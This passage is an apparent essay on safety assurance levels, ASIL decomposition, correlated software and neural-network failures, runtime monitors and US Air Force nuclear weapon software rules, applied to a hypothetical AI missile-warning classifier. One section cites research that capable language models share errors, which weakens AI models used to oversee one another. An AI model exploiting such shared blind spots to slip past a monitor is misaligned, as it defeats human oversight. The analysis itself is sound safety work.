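The 2010 edition, ARP4754A, assigns levels to functions and components separately. A function, such as moving the flaps, has a function development assurance level (FDAL), which determines how thoroughly engineers must develop and check it. Each piece of software or electronic hardware has an item development assurance level (IDAL), which for software is the level used in DO-178C.

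For each failure condition, engineers list the combinations of errors that could cause it. EASA's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, which the Brazilian, Canadian, European and US authorities wrote between 2022 and 2025, gives the example of flaps that stop working without any warning to the pilots, which it treats as catastrophic. One combination is a software error that stops the command channel from releasing the flap brakes and another that stops the monitoring channel from reporting the fault. If only the first error occurred, the pilots would get a warning, and if only the second did, the flaps would still move.

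If the members of such a combination are independent, some can have a lower level. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008) presented this rule while ARP4754A was still a draft, and the published edition kept it.

| Failure condition | Members not independent | Independent members, option 1 | Independent members, option 2 | Lowest level for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A | Two at B | C |
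| Hazardous | B | One at B | Two at C | D |
| Major | C | One at C | Two at D | Set by their own effects |

Every member must also meet the level for the worst effect it could have by itself. The work of combining the members stays at the original level, which is A for a catastrophic condition.

Engineers must not apply the rule again to its own results, because they could then replace each level B member with two at level C, and four level C programs would pass for one at level A. Beland, a Boeing engineer, mocked such reasoning as "DALgebra". He reported that CAST, the regulators' group, had raised concerns about the draft. In reply, he stressed that two level B items do not easily make a level A function, and that the rule did not endorse n-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification.

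Two level B programs would rarely save money, because the developer would have to meet 138 objectives (69 for each program) instead of the 71 for a single level A program. The other option is more attractive for a neural network, because a small conventional program could be developed to level A and the network to level C. Regulators have so far refused to give machine learning a reduced level on these grounds.

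SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) kept the general principles, but the detailed procedure for assigning levels moved to ARP4761A, the companion guide to safety assessment.

### Different functions and different designs

Two functions are functionally independent if their tasks differ enough that one mistake in the requirements is unlikely to affect both. EASA does not consider two functions independent if they come from the same requirement written once as text and once as a diagram. It recommends a backup function that is simpler than the main one or uses fewer sensors.

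Item development independence means that developers build two components differently, for example with different designs, programming languages or software tools, so that one design or coding mistake is unlikely to appear in both. This gives no protection if the requirement is wrong. Two separate teams could have written MCAS in different languages without coding errors, and both versions would still have pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one broken sensor.

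The levels depend on whether the developer can show independence between functions, between items, or both. With both, the functions and the items can have lower levels. If two different functions run on a common item, that item keeps the top level. If two different items carry out the same function, only the items can have lower levels. If two companies each trained a network to recognise missile launches, the networks would at best be independent items carrying out the same function, so their shared requirement would still need level A treatment.

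The four authorities wrote their report partly because they had disagreed about how much a high level proves. They concluded that careful development makes errors less likely, while an error-tolerant design limits the harm from those that remain, and that neither can replace the other. They recognised that a complex system, such as computerised flight controls, may not tolerate every possible error, in which case its developer must identify and justify the remaining weaknesses. Under their report, that justification can rely on pilots only to a limited extent, because developers can test a crew's response to a known scenario but not to an unknown error.

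In the flap example, the two channels use identical chips for input and output, so one design error could make both report the wrong flap position to the flight controls. The software therefore attaches a check value to the position before sending it through the chips, much as NORAD did after its chip turned zeros into 2s. If the position and check value don't match, the receiver uses a safe default. This works because the channels' shared weakness is known and the check against it is done outside the chips.

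### How a car function gets its ASIL

In aviation, the level depends mainly on the severity of the failure. ISO 26262 also considers exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and controllability, which is how easily the people involved could avoid harm.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
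| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | None | Almost every drive | None |

The standard has a table of results for every combination, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough. Steering that locks at speed might be S3, E4 and C3, for a total of 10 and ASIL D. Losing the headlights on an unlit road might be S3, E3 and C2, for a total of 8 and ASIL B.

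Exposure describes the driving situation, regardless of how often the fault occurs. The exposure class for headlight failure depends only on how often people drive in the dark, so it is the same for headlights that fail constantly and headlights that fail once in a million hours.

### The ASIL of a false nuclear warning

Under this table, a false alarm from the warning classifier that contributed to a nuclear launch would be S3, because the scale has nothing above fatal injury. One death and a hundred million deaths therefore get the same rating.

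The exposure class depends on how the analyst describes the situation. The classifier runs all day, which suggests E4. But a false alarm is most dangerous during a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack. Such crises happen less than once a year, which suggests E1.

| Situation | Ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm on any watch, officers unable to correct it | S3, E4, C3 | ASIL D |
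| False alarm in a nuclear crisis, officers unable to correct it | S3, E1, C3 | ASIL A |
| False alarm in a nuclear crisis, at least 90% of crews able to correct it | S3, E1, C2 | QM |
| Missed attack, officers unable to detect it in time | S3, E1, C3 | ASIL A |

A fault that could help start a nuclear war might therefore need less evidence than a fault in a car's headlights. In the third case, the developer could be free of the standard's safety requirements altogether. ISO 26262 warns analysts not to describe situations so narrowly that the ASIL falls inappropriately, but here the narrow description is also more accurate, because the crisis is what makes the false alarm so dangerous.

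The exposure discount is reasonable for cars because a rare situation means few crashes, and each crash harms a limited number of people. The exposure classes differ by roughly a factor of ten, so moving from E4 to E1 means the danger arises about a thousandth as often. A nuclear war could kill a hundred million times as many people as a crash with one death. On a scale with the same tenfold steps, severity would need about eight more classes above S3 to reflect that difference.

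A nuclear authority could still borrow the practice of rating controllability separately, because it forces the developer to state how much depends on the crew. It should not borrow the severity scale or let rarity offset an outcome that would be unacceptable even once. Aviation also allows for rarity in limited cases. The draft Beland presented let the level of a protective system, such as a fire or wind shear warning, depend on the probability of the external event. An analyst might use that to justify a lower level for missed attacks, which require a real attack, but it would not apply to false alarms, which can happen without any external event.

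### Splitting an ASIL

Once a requirement has an ASIL, engineers can divide it between independent elements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) allows the following schemes, and any that result in higher levels.

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

Each element must meet the whole original requirement by itself. If the requirement is that a car must not accelerate without a command from the driver, either element must be able to prevent unwanted acceleration when the other fails. Engineers write the original level in brackets after the new one. When they split an ASIL D requirement into two at level B, they label both B(D) so that nobody later mistakes them for ordinary ASIL B requirements.

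Unlike ARP4754A, ISO 26262 lets engineers decompose a requirement more than once. Each B(D) requirement can become two at A(D), so in principle four independent elements at ASIL A could together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. Engineers would need to show sufficient independence at every step, which becomes harder as the number of elements grows.

Decomposition does not change the targets for random hardware failures. For an ASIL D safety goal, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours, and the complete system must still meet it when both halves are at ASIL B. Decomposition relaxes only the precautions against mistakes in development, because an independent second element can catch a design error in the first but does not make the chips in either one last longer.

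Under ISO 26262, installing the same program twice generally does not count as independence. The standard also generally excludes the part that chooses between channels from decomposition, because if that part fails, it can select the faulty channel when the other is working.

### Looking for dependent failures

Before accepting lower levels, engineers carry out a dependent-failure analysis. They look for cascading failures, which spread from one element to the other, and for common causes that affect both.

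Freedom from interference deals only with the first kind. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics industry, describes three ways software elements can interfere with each other: through memory, timing and communication. Partitioning can block the first two and part of the third. But two partitions that read the same false sensor value will both go wrong without interfering with each other. Independence therefore requires more than freedom from interference, so showing that the classifier cannot damage the display program does not establish that the two are independent.

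Engineers check each pair of supposedly independent elements for anything they share, such as a power supply, clock, sensor, supplier, specification or software tool. For each shared item, they must remove the link, add a safeguard, or explain why it cannot lead to a breach of the safety requirement. The 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* added guidance on this analysis, including a framework for identifying dependent failures.

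The method works best when something has broken, but a camera and a laser scanner can both miss a pedestrian in thick fog while working as designed. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) proposes ways to extend the analysis to such technological shortcomings. Neural networks need that extension even more than sensors do, since most of their errors do not come from a fault that an engineer could find and repair.

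### Why the probabilities do not multiply

The assurance levels give no basis for justifying lower levels by multiplying failure rates, as in the earlier example of two components that fail together once in a million uses. Beland complained that engineers had often improperly linked assurance levels to probabilities. EASA's report likewise allows development errors into its safety analysis only as qualitative entries.

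More fundamentally, the multiplication is wrong because some inputs are harder than others. Even when several teams write software without communicating, their versions are more likely to fail on the same difficult inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee explained in a 1985 paper.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x, and let p be the average of θ(x) over all inputs. If the teams work independently, the probability that two programs both fail on a random input is

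P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so for programs produced this way multiplication gives the most optimistic possible answer.

Suppose two networks never misjudge ordinary missile tracks, but one track in a hundred is unusual, and each network has a 10% chance of misjudging an unusual track. Each network then fails on one track in 1,000. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of tracks, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. This happens even if the networks share no power supply or bug and their developers have no contact.

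In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs built by different methods. The probability of joint failure then becomes

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here the covariance measures whether inputs that are difficult for method A are also difficult for method B. It can be zero, or even negative if each method does well on the inputs that are difficult for the other. A second element that works differently can therefore be more useful than one that is merely more accurate. For example, if a radar program has no particular difficulty with the tracks that the classifier gets wrong, it might be a better check than a more accurate alternative.

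### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program analysed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted into the experiment.

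Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs, roughly a tenth as many. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed together.

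Some of the shared failures came from tricky geometry, such as points on a straight line, which different programmers mishandled in different ways. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that programs can fail together without containing the same mistake.

The programmers were students, the problem was small, and random inputs are not the inputs a real system would receive, so the factor of ten should not be applied to other software. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that separate teams do not guarantee independent failures. Diversity might well improve reliability, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude otherwise, but a developer has to measure the improvement instead of calculating it from an assumption of independence.

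### Errors shared by trained models

Trained models have even more opportunity to make similar errors, because their developers often use overlapping data and similar designs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

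Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But larger, more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their architectures and suppliers differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A buyer who chose the two best models on the market could therefore get less independence than one who chose two weaker models, although better models also make fewer mistakes.

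These figures do not transfer directly to missile tracks. The 60% is how often the models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. With only two possible answers, "launch" and "no launch", two networks that are both wrong always agree. A warning authority would need to measure how often the second network is wrong on the tracks that the first gets wrong. If each network misjudges one track in 1,000, but the second also misjudges 30% of the tracks that the first gets wrong, it catches only 70% of the first network's errors.

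Research on image recognition is probably a closer guide. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) found that pairs of networks made less correlated errors when their training methods differed more. Changing the starting weights reduces the correlation much less than changing the data or what the network learns to do.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki recommended a version of this approach in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), well before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its separate specification for AI in cars. They doubted that better training data alone could make a network's error rate low enough for a high ASIL, so they proposed using several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of possible error. The scheme is useful, but it would miss cases where all the recognisers make the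 same mistake, which are the cases that matter for decomposition. Salay and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen.

### A monitor and a fallback

Salay and colleagues also suggested limiting a network to a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviour. Similarly, a runtime monitor checks only whether the system is still within safe limits, not whether the network's answer is right.

Suppose a neural network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera, while a monitor uses satellite navigation to measure the aircraft's distance from the edge. If the monitor needs one second to detect a drift of one metre per second towards the edge, and the brakes then need two seconds to stop the aircraft, the monitor's threshold must be at least three metres from the edge. A larger margin is safer but causes more unnecessary stops. The monitor does not need to recognise the centreline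 in a camera image, so engineers can write and test it as conventional software.

ISO 26262 assigns the higher level to the monitor in such a design. An ASIL D requirement could become D(D) for the monitor and QM(D) for the network. The developer must still show that the monitor and network are independent, and that the monitor covers the network's dangerous errors. If the network also used the satellite position, for example, one bad position could cause errors in both.

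Cofer and colleagues demonstrated this arrangement on a neural network for aircraft taxiing in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). Several different monitors kept the system safe despite defects in the network. *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance* (2022), also led by Cofer, describes flight tests of the method with a network that helps an aircraft avoid other traffic. These tests show that the network, monitors and fallback can work together on a real aircraft, but a short series of flights cannot establish how often the monitors would miss a dangerous error.

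### What could check the warning classifier

The taxiing monitor can measure what matters, the aircraft's distance from the edge. The classifier's monitor would have no equivalent measurement, because nobody can confirm that a missile launch is real until other sensors have had time to observe it. It would have to judge the same question as the classifier by other means, and the best candidates all either share something with the classifier or become available late.

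| Possible check | What it shares with the classifier | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| A second network trained on the same examples | Tracks, examples and requirement | Corrupted weights or a hardware fault |
| Fixed rules about how rockets accelerate and brighten | Tracks | Scores that do not fit the physics of a launch |
| A satellite viewing from another angle | Possibly the software that builds tracks | Reflected sunlight or a faulty detector |
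| Radar | Very little | Most false launches, but only later |
| The officers | The score, if they see it first | Errors that conflict with their other evidence |

The fixed rules are the best place to start. A missile under power keeps accelerating and sunlit cloud does not, and a program that checks for acceleration could be short enough to develop at level A. It would have some functional independence because it follows a stated rule instead of learning from examples. But it would need several detections to judge the acceleration, which takes time, and it would accept a realistic test scenario that had leaked into the tracks. A second satellite with its own track software would guard against more of these shared weaknesses.

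Even with a truly independent check, the classifier's two safety requirements, to avoid false alarms and to avoid missing attacks, conflict with each other. Steering and braking examples tend to hide this difficulty. Suppose each element wrongly reports a launch on one harmless track in 1,000 and misses 20 real missiles in 1,000. If the elements were fully independent, which is the most favourable case, different ways of combining them would give the following results.

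| When the system reports a launch | False alarms | Missed missiles |
|---|---|---|
| One element, used alone | 1 in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 |
| Both of two elements agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 40 in 1,000 |
| Either of two elements reports it | About 2 in 1,000 | 0.4 in 1,000 |
| At least two of three elements agree | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 1.2 in 1,000 |

Requiring both reports to agree greatly reduces false alarms but doubles missed missiles. Accepting either report has the opposite effect. ISO 26262 requires each element to satisfy the original requirement by itself, so a pair of elements combined in one way can support decomposition for the requirement to avoid false alarms or the requirement to avoid missed missiles, but not both. A third independent element helps with both, but even a second is hard to find.

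The display can partly avoid this problem because it does not have to give a single answer. It could show every track flagged by either the classifier or the fixed rules, but mark a launch as "confirmed" only when both flagged it. That would reduce the chance of hiding a real missile without presenting an alarm from only one element as an established attack. But officers would still have to take the unconfirmed tracks seriously after seeing many false alarms, because those tracks would include any real missiles that one element had missed.

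The classifier also needs a fallback for when the monitor flags its scores as unreliable. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and designers can aim to keep a weapon inert, but if a warning centre goes silent, an attack may go undetected. Where switching an element off cannot prevent the harm, ISO 26262 requires the developer to show that the remaining independent elements will be sufficiently available.

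A reasonable fallback would withhold the scores but keep every track on the screen, with the results of the fixed rules and a clear notice that the classifier was out of use. The officers would then judge the tracks as crews did before the classifier existed. This is slower, so the authority would need to keep enough officers on duty and have them practise regularly without scores. The classifier is most likely to become unreliable on unusual inputs, and without that practice the officers would be judging unfamiliar tracks with a method they rarely used.

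## The US Air Force rules for nuclear weapon software

Unlike a warning centre, which cannot safely go silent, a nuclear weapon can stay inert when something goes wrong. The US Air Force relies on this in its rules for nuclear weapon software, which have their own criticality scheme. The scheme ranks software by how it could affect the signals that ready a weapon for use, rather than by the harm its failure could cause, presumably because the worst harm is the same in every case.

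The rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a 60-page manual known as DAFMAN 91-119, which the department last changed in August 2022. More than 80 experts met for three days to rewrite it, partly to keep up with emerging technology, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the meeting to June 2025 and the expected publication to later that year. The 2022 text was still on the Air Force's publications site in July 2026, so the new edition seems to be late.

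### Four surety standards

Surety is the American term for the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) still defines it that way. According to Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), the Defense Department also includes reliability.

The Air Force manual implements four Defense Department standards. Each requires "positive measures" for one purpose:

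- **Accidents:** to prevent a weapon that is in an accident, or that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield.
- **Deliberate acts:** to prevent anyone from prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon on purpose, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of a competent authority.
- **Inadvertent acts:** to prevent the same four steps from happening by mistake, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones such as a fire.
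- **Security:** to keep weapons adequately secure.

None of the four standards covers whether an order is based on accurate information. If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm and the crews carried out the order correctly, the launch would comply with the second standard.

### Barriers inside the weapon

The oldest of these measures are physical. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. Neither exploded, but a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft experiences much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose, so the fall does not show that anyone wanted the bomb to explode.

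Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, responded to this and other accidents with three design principles, which Donnell defines. *Isolation* keeps energy that could set off the weapon away from the parts needed for a nuclear detonation. *Incompatibility* means the barriers open only for energy or information that an accident is very unlikely to produce. *Inoperability* means some part the weapon needs will predictably stop working.

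Designers combine the principles by using stronglinks and weaklinks. A stronglink is a switch that blocks energy until it receives a pattern called a unique signal. A weaklink is a part without which the weapon cannot detonate, and it is designed to fail permanently under stress. For example, if a stronglink holds up to 600°C and a weaklink fails at 250°C (invented figures), a fire would disable the weapon well before the stronglink failed.

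A short circuit can supply plenty of electricity but is very unlikely to produce the right signal pattern. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992) therefore treats the signal as an unambiguous way to communicate the intent to detonate. In one missile warhead, each of two stronglinks needs its own signal, an arrangement a Sandia engineer compared to two doors in a vault (Sandia Lab News, 2013).

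Donnell argues that testing cannot make a weapon safe. Destructive tests are too expensive, and no number of them could cover every possible accident. Designers instead rely on passive features whose behaviour follows from basic physical properties, such as a material's melting point. Weaver, another Sandia engineer, describes how this approach supports very demanding safety claims with only limited testing. A neural network has no comparable features, so almost all the evidence for its behaviour has to come from tests.

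### From a person's decision to the weapon

Software operates earlier, between the crew and these barriers. The Department of the Air Force uses the term Critical Signal for an action or message that helps activate or disable a function that readies a nuclear weapon for use. There are seven main types.

| Critical Signal | What it does |
|---|---|
| Authorize | Enters the code that unlocks the weapon for use |
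| Prearm | Gives the first consent in a nuclear mission, which the crew can still reverse |
| Navigation Validation | Confirms the target's location before the weapon's fuze can work |
| Launch | Starts the rocket motors of a ground-launched missile |
| Release | Separates the weapon from an aircraft |
| Arm | Readies the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system |
| Safing Command | Returns the weapon to a state in which it cannot detonate |

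Every Critical Signal must begin with human intent, meaning the action of an authorised person. The Safing Command is a partial exception, because the system may also send it automatically after a fault. The office in charge of a weapon system must trace each signal from the human action to the function the signal activates. It must also list every component along the way, how that component could affect the signal, and what protects the signal from it.

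A bomber's software may not store the unique signal for prearming a bomb in a directly usable form, and can assemble it only after a crew member gives consent. The signal might then pass through a device that converts it from one digital format to another. If the signal is encrypted and the device cannot interpret it, the device has no safety impact. A component does have a safety impact if its design lets it interpret the signal, or if it could change the signal dangerously without the receiver detecting the change. Software is "nuclear critical" if it has that kind of impact or could block a Safing Command.

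The receiving software must check every bit of the message. Programmers must also choose bit patterns for the valid values such that two flipped bits cannot turn one value into another. In 1980, one flipped bit in NORAD's filler messages was enough to produce false reports of missiles. The software overwrites its own copy of the unique signal after sending it.

The software must receive two separate human affirmations that nobody could give by accident before it takes the final, irreversible step of Launch or Release. A single action is enough to withdraw consent. Once the software has both affirmations, it may carry out the step automatically.

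### Three kinds of verification

The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch decides how thoroughly to verify each component. The strictest process is a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), followed by a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) and regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after an update.

| Verification | Typical trigger | What it looks for | Who does it |
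|---|---|---|---|
| NSCCA | The software starts, checks or could alter a Critical Signal, or shares memory with software that could | Errors, unintended actions and sabotage | An independent organisation |
| NSATE | The software passes on targeting data, supplies navigation data or tests weapon components | Failures to meet nuclear safety requirements | An independent organisation |
| Regression testing | An update to other software could have unexpected effects on Critical Signals | Side effects of the update | Usually the developer |

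The Department of the Air Force defines "independent" much more strictly than DO-178C, which requires only that someone other than the author check the work. A separate company or government organisation with its own management and funding must perform an NSCCA or NSATE. The developer may not hire that organisation's former members to work on the same program for at least three years. The verifiers report the defects they find without revealing which test exposed them, so the developer cannot tailor the software to the tests. They also rebuild the software from its source code and compare it bit for bit with the version the developer delivered.

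The manual recommends an NSCCA for any program in the same memory partition as nuclear critical software that affects a Critical Signal. Suppose one program on a bomber's computer sends the prearm signal and another records engine temperatures. If they share a partition, verifiers have to search the temperature recorder for sabotage. If the recorder has its own partition, it may need only regression testing after an update. The department therefore requires ARINC 653 or equivalent memory partitioning wherever the software uses a real-time operating system. It also warns that multicore chips generally need additional partitioning in space and time.

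The Air Force rules also allow something like ISO 26262's decomposition. A component that supplies navigation data normally needs an NSATE, but the office can omit the NSATE when the weapon system combines two independent sources that work differently, such as radar and inertial sensors. The program that combines the two sources would most likely need an NSCCA. ISO 26262 is similarly strict about the part that chooses between channels.

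Human involvement can also lower the level. A security system that protects the weapon without human intervention needs an NSCCA, whereas one that works with people needs only an NSATE. Boeing similarly counted on pilots to intervene when it classified MCAS. The Air Force manual does not require measuring how reliably people catch the security system's errors.

The manual's second attachment covers software that developers update frequently and automatically. Nuclear critical software may not take any input from such programs. It can send them status information, but only over a one-way physical link. This would suit Colonel Rose's proposal to predict maintenance needs with AI. A neural network could receive a launch system's status and be retrained every month, but it couldn't send anything back. However, if crews used its predictions to decide whether a weapon component was fit for use,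 the network would probably count as test equipment and could need an NSATE.

### A signal that fails and a signal that will not stop

The manual distinguishes between Critical Signals that give consent and those that withdraw it. If the software fails to pass on a crew member's consent, the weapon does not work, which is generally a reliability problem. Failing to pass on a withdrawal of consent is a safety problem, because the weapon stays ready against the crew's wishes. Safing Commands therefore take priority over all other messages. The speed of every other Critical Signal is not a safety concern.

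This asymmetry permits simple safeguards. The Department of the Air Force suggests placing a small device between the main processor and the function it controls. The processor keeps sending a "keep alive" message, and the device deactivates the function if the messages stop. If the processor normally sends ten messages a second and the device waits half a second before acting, a crashed program leaves the function active for about half a second at most. Engineers can verify the small device thoroughly and spend less effort proving that the large program will keep running.

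The safeguard works because a weapon has a safe state, which a missile warning system lacks. The nearest equivalent would be a clear notice that the system is out of order. That would be fairly safe when tensions were low and other sensors were working. In a crisis, leaders might suspect that the enemy had disabled the satellites as the first step of an attack, and an accurate fault message could then push them towards launching. A "keep alive" device also would not catch a false score from a warning classifier that was running normally.

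A nuclear authority could still adopt the asymmetry as policy by treating false alarms as safety failures and missed attacks as reliability failures. That would be reasonable for a country whose missile submarines could retaliate after an attack, since it could wait for better evidence. A country that depended on land-based missiles would have more reason to object, because a missed attack could destroy them before anyone gave an order. The choice depends on a country's forces and war plans, so a software engineer cannot make it.

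### A neural network under the manual

The manual does not mention machine learning, neural networks or artificial intelligence. However, its definition of software includes data files that affect what a weapon system does, so a network's weights would count as software. If a developer wanted to put a small network, fixed after training, on the path of a Critical Signal, four of the rules would matter most.

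Under the first, verifiers should examine the source code, and all of the code, including any that another program generated, should be "intelligible and easily audited". The code that multiplies and adds would meet this standard, but the weights would not, because an auditor could confirm only that the file contained the numbers the developer had delivered.

The rule against unused code would not be an obstacle for a simple neural network. The Department of the Air Force prefers statement coverage as proof that every instruction has a use, and a single test can execute every statement in such a network.

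The Air Force requires deterministic execution only for software that cancels Critical Signals or issues Safing Commands. Such software can't use anything that makes the order of execution unpredictable, including random algorithms and assigning work to cores while the program runs. Whether a neural network could comply would depend on the hardware. A small network on one processor core could, but a GPU program that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive probably could not.

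The fourth rule is the main barrier. In an NSCCA, verifiers must show that the system performs only authorised functions, only when authorised, "and nothing else". A network that reads 20 numbers, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10⁶⁰ possible inputs. Testing a billion of them per second would take 10⁵¹ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. A conventional program with the same inputs has just as many combinations, but a reviewer can read its code, sort the inputs into a few cases and reason about each, which is rarely possible with a trained network.

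The search for sabotage would be difficult for the same reason, because someone who tampers with the training data leaves no suspicious line of code. The department guards against tampering with compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine code. It recommends buying them without letting the seller learn that they are for a nuclear weapon. It has no corresponding rule for training data.

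Several other requirements in the manual's later chapters would restrict how a developer built the network:

- New programs must be in Ada, C or C++, with limited exceptions for assembly language, and must not compile parts of themselves while running.
- Developers may use open-source or commercial code only if they can review the source fully. Real-time operating systems have their own rules.
- Programs may not request more memory after starting up, and must run from the same memory layout every time.
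- General-purpose computers, such as ordinary workstations, may not affect Critical Signals.
- Moving a program to a different processor, or rebuilding it with changed tools, calls for new verification.

A network that keeps learning in service changes its weights but not its instructions, so a ban on self-modifying code may not cover it. The rule that only certified configurations may enter service would be a better reason to prohibit such a network.

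These rules are not an absolute ban, because a program office can apply for a deviation from any of them. Under the navigation rules, navigation data that can only block a Launch or Release does not need an NSATE, provided Navigation Validation does not depend on that data. By the same logic, a network that could only veto a launch, for example because the commands looked abnormal, would be easier to justify on safety grounds than one that could start or approve a launch. False vetoes would make the weapon less reliable, so commanders might well object.

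### Software before the decision

The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon. It leaves out some software that other agencies certify, including the National Security Agency's encryption software and the Energy Department's own weapon software. It also exempts some widely used commercial programs in storage and maintenance facilities.

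The most significant omission for AI is aircraft mission planning software, which the Department of the Air Force does not require to have nuclear safety certification. Its reasoning is that the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. From then on, the manual requires the data to be protected as a Critical Signal. If an AI planner proposed the wrong coordinates and an officer entered them without noticing the error, every later component would protect the wrong coordinates.

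The same boundary excludes the warning classifier. Its score could influence a president's decision, but Critical Signals begin only when an authorised person acts on that decision. Most public proposals for AI in nuclear command fall outside the manual for the same reason, though other rules, some of them secret, may apply.

### Leveson's case against new software

A stronger position is that nuclear systems should avoid such software altogether. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) credits the absence of accidental detonations to isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, and to simple mechanical devices that engineers could trust to a very high degree. Designers kept software out of those safeguards. Leveson wants developers of nuclear command systems to remove unnecessary complexity and use hardware instead of software wherever hardware is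 easier to assure. She would prohibit AI as "unassurable" and does not expect new analysis methods to change that in the foreseeable future.

She mainly argues that complex systems can cause accidents even when no part fails. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used her hazard analysis method to look for ways its interceptors could launch by mistake. The published examples describe a fictional system of the same kind. In one, a computer enables firing when an operator gives permission and at least one track is active. Operators could choose which events made a track inactive, and if they switched off every option, old tracks stayed active forever. If an operator then gave permission by accident, the computer would enable firing with no threat in the sky, even though every component worked as designed. In another example, a test command could reach a live launch station during a brief delay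 in updating the station's status. This closely resembles what happened at NORAD in 1979.

For the weapon itself, her case is very strong. A mechanical barrier works well, engineers can explain why, and a neural network would add nothing that a safety authority needs.

The case for keeping software out of critical functions is weaker for missile warning. No mechanical device can tell a rocket from sunlight on a cloud, so some combination of people and software has to do it. Leveson attributes the harmless outcome of past false alarms mostly to conservative engineering. That is partly right, since the direct path for sensor data helped the crews in 1979 and 1980. But the crews' judgment was also essential, and the alarms came from conventional computers. Leveson accepts that avoiding software in critical functions "will not be possible going forward", and she cites the Space Shuttle's flight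 software as proof that disciplined teams can write very reliable code.

The best reply to Leveson's ban on AI draws on her own theory. If safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, engineers could tolerate an untrustworthy component by limiting what it can affect. The Air Force's one-way link does this for frequently updated software. But the reply works only where engineers can enforce the limit, as when they stop a maintenance program from sending data to a launch computer. They cannot stop a score on a screen from influencing the officer who reads it. A developer who wanted to use the classifier despite Leveson's objection would have to show that crews make better judgments with it than without it, including when it is wrong.

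## The first neural network approvals in aviation and their limits

Leveson would ban AI from nuclear command on the grounds that it cannot be assured. Aviation regulators have started to define what evidence would be enough to assure AI, at least for small neural networks in minor roles. The FAA has agreed with one company on how to certify such a network, and EASA is examining several others. There is no public sign that either regulator has accepted a neural network for a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

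### A network that recommends an altitude

An airliner's most efficient altitude changes during a flight as it burns fuel and the winds change. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level that suggests the best altitude to the pilots. The conventional algorithm needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how the company then approached the FAA.

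Collins deliberately chose a function that could do little harm. The pilots decide whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is at level D. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said at an industry conference that the network added no new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes him as saying that the work with the FAA took more than a year.

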